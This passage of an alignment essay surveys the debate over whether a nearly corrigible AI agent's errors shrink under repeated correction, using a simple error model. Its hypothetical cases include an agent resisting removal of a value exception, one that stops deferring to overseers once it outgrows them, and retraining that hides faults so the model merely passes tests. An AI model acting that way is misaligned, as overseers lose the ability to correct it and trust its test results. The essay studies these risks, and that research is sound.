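If even one kind of error grows instead of shrinking, it can eventually outweigh the correction of all the others. Suppose an agent has 1,000 separate kinds of error, each of size 0.001, and each round of correction halves 999 of them while the last grows by 10%. The total error falls from 1 to about 0.003 in 11 rounds, so correction appears to be working, but the total then rises and passes 1 again in round 73.

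Rohin Shah, who defends the basin argument, replies that one reason can cover all the directions, because an intelligent agent that wants to stay corrigible will avoid any change that it expects to make it less corrigible. In the same way, most of a careful person's glasses stay intact even though most ways of handling a glass would break it. Shah also regards goal drift as a failure of ability, so he expects it to become rarer as agents become more intelligent. Byrnes answers that an agent might become dangerous before it learns to keep its goals stable.

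Shah's reply works better for a fully corrigible agent than for a nearly corrigible one, and Shah agrees that it is much less obvious how accurate the first attempt has to be. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that does whatever its supervisor wants, except that it won't allow Amazonian frogs to go extinct. It seems more than 99.9% corrigible, because the exception hardly ever matters. But the agent would resist any attempt to remove the exception, and would be better at resisting if it were more intelligent. Knowing what share of requests an agent obeys therefore isn't enough to tell whether it would help to correct the rest.

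### When tests stop finding faults

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen accepts that correction works at first but argues that it soon stops making progress, because engineers can fix only the flaws they can detect. He compares them to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of ship only on a lake, but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The lake tests soon stop finding leaks, and the builders then need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

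After an AI system has helped to run perhaps ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives, it is in a situation that earlier tests did not cover. Suppose it has behaved well because it seeks the approval of an imagined overseer, but it consults this overseer only on matters where the overseer would know more. Once it knows more than any overseer, it stops consulting one, and the habit no longer restrains it. No earlier test would have shown the problem, and the agent itself could only have guessed at it.

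Retraining can also hide faults. When developers train a model on examples of its bad behavior, the behavior goes away, but they can't tell whether they removed the cause or taught the model to pass the test. Suppose tests reveal 80% of an agent's error, and each round of training halves the part they reveal. If a quarter of the error that disappears is only hidden, the visible error shrinks towards zero while the hidden error doubles, from 20% of the original total to 40%. The agent then looks nearly perfect in tests, but k is 1 for the remaining error.

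In the discussion of Gillen's post, one reader asked why there couldn't be a middle stage in which the agent begins to notice a problem and reports it while it still wants to be corrected. Gillen conceded that this can happen but thought most such changes would be sudden, since people who notice that they don't endorse a habit usually notice it all at once. The reader replied that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and that people tend to lose their religion in stages. Gillen accepted religion as a decent analogy and compared the engineers to a pastor who tries to catch the doubts early, which sometimes works. How much warning developers would get is thus an open empirical question, and the case for a basin depends heavily on the answer.

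Another researcher, Seth Herd, had been more optimistic but now agrees that there isn't much of a basin, although an AI system of roughly human ability might still give real help before it discovers that its goals differ from ours. By contrast, Roger Dearnaley expects correction to get stronger as agents become more capable, because they can do more of it themselves. He adds that an agent that reasons well about probabilities never becomes impossible to correct, because after about 30 bits of contrary evidence, or odds of a billion to one, it should start looking for an explanation it had missed.

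But ordinary updating can't raise the probability of a goal that the agent's model leaves out, as Carey showed with faulty priors. Dearnaley's agent would have to be able to invent new hypotheses about its own goal, and want to do so. Gillen similarly argues that some nearly aligned agents would repair themselves, but that the dangerous flaws are those an agent sees no reason to change when it reflects on them.

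Gillen agrees that each repair improves the odds a little, but considers the iterative approach "near guaranteed to fail." Gillen reached this estimate by imagining, for several possible designs, flaws that would pass every test and cause trouble later, and admits that deliberately searching for flaws can exaggerate the risk. The argument gives a good reason to expect correction to slow down, but much less reason to be nearly certain that it will fail.

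### Near misses on corrigibility and on human values

Max Harms's *0. CAST* (2024) proposes building agents whose only goal is corrigibility ("corrigibility as singular target"). Most goals give an agent a reason to protect them, so an agent with a slightly wrong version of human values would resist correction. Harms argues that corrigibility is almost unique in being a useful goal that doesn't give the agent this reason. A nearly corrigible agent should therefore help its developers fix its remaining errors. In the model, this means k is below 1 for a near miss on corrigibility and at least 1 for a near miss on human values.

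Unlike Christiano, Harms doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge by itself from training an agent to satisfy people's immediate preferences. Harms also says that a nearly corrigible agent may learn to be less corrigible over time, because power and self-protection help with most tasks. Even in 2024, Harms was unsure whether this effect would be stronger in practice than the push toward corrigibility.

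In November 2025, after conversations with Gillen and others, Harms withdrew part of the case. The most serious flaw was in a proposed formula for a person's power, which a corrigible agent was supposed to maximize. The formula uses two random sets of values, the person's actual values and a reference set, and scores every outcome by the reference set. Power is the score when the person asks for what the reference set favors, minus the score when they ask for what they actually want.

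Suppose each set of values is equally likely to favor red or blue. The favored color is worth 1, the other color 0, and a ruined world is worth −10 to everyone. If the agent always obeys, the formula gives 0 when the two sets agree and 1 when they differ, for an average of 0.5. Now suppose the agent ruins the world whenever people ask for what they actually want, and obeys otherwise. When the sets agree, both scores are −10 and cancel. When they differ, the formula gives 1 − (−10) = 11, so the average is 5.5. An agent that maximized this formula would choose the second policy over always obeying, and since people usually ask for what they want, it would nearly always ruin the world.

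Harms also concluded that the basin picture obscures a problem, which is that two agents can be close in how corrigible they are but very different in their weights or architecture. A small improvement in corrigibility might then require building an almost entirely new mind, which could throw the agent out of the basin. In the model, strong correction would come with a large u. Harms now agrees with Gillen that, without a better theory of how minds work, developers will run out of detectable faults long before an agent is robustly corrigible.

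Despite these concessions, Harms still considers corrigibility a better target than human values, because a near miss may be recoverable and because corrigibility is a simpler idea to convey to a machine. One reader of *0. CAST* thinks this advantage is important but weaker and less reliable than the basin metaphor suggests. The same reader regards the shortage of detectable faults as a criticism of current training methods rather than of corrigibility as a target. That distinction is fair, but developers who use current methods would face the problem whichever target they chose.

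### When the overseer is wrong

So far, error has meant the difference between the agent's values and its overseer's. Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) points out that overseers can also be wrong about their own values. They may put too much weight on a current ideology, refuse to hear arguments against their moral beliefs, or make innocent mistakes about what kinds of experience are safe to try. Even if correction removed the agent's error completely, the overseer's error would remain.

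Dai therefore argues that a corrigible agent is safe only if there is also a broad basin of attraction around people's true values, so that people and the agent eventually correct the overseer's mistakes. But if that basin exists, an agent that tries to learn human values directly could also benefit from it, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage.

One reply is that the basin may be wide in some dimensions and narrow in others, and that a process could stay inside it by examining its own reasoning as careful philosophers do. Dai doubted that people would be careful enough, and generously estimated that the equivalent of three people were working full-time on the relevant questions. Another commenter argued that corrigibility at least guards against locking in a wrong guess about values, whereas direct value learning may make its guess permanent. Dai answered that overseers with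 bad habits of thought could lock in their mistakes too. A third commenter asked whether the process would have one end point or several, since the agent changes the society that later corrects it. Errors could then shrink steadily while the process moves towards an outcome that people today would reject.

Dai's objection matters less for shutdown itself, because an agent can obey a mistaken overseer's order to stop as reliably as a wise one's. The objection becomes relevant if the agent's influence on its overseer prevents the order from being given, which is the kind of failure that Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition rules out.

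### What a theorem would need

No theorem settles whether errors shrink or grow. To state one, a theorist would first have to define:

- a space of agents, with a distance that can compare different architectures as well as different weights
- a correction rule, which gives the probability of each possible successor when a given agent and overseer respond to given test results
- a measure of error that includes flaws which no current test reveals.

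The theorem would then have to show that, for every agent with an error below some threshold c, the next agent's error is at most k times the current error plus u, where k is below 1 and u is below c(1 − k). The next error is then less than kc + c(1 − k) = c, so every later agent's error also stays below c. But if each round independently had a 1% chance of breaking this rule, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without breaking it would be 37%.

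If several kinds of error affect one another, a matrix replaces k, and all its eigenvalues must be smaller than 1 in absolute value. This formalizes Byrnes's demand that correction work in every direction. The stability theorems for a single change could at most help to limit u, because they describe no mechanism that moves an agent back towards corrigibility.

Developers could already estimate k for a particular flaw by training it into a model, letting the model help choose the training data for its successor, and measuring whether the flaw shrinks. But they would know what to look for, so the result would be weak evidence about the flaws that worry Gillen, which nobody has yet thought to test for.
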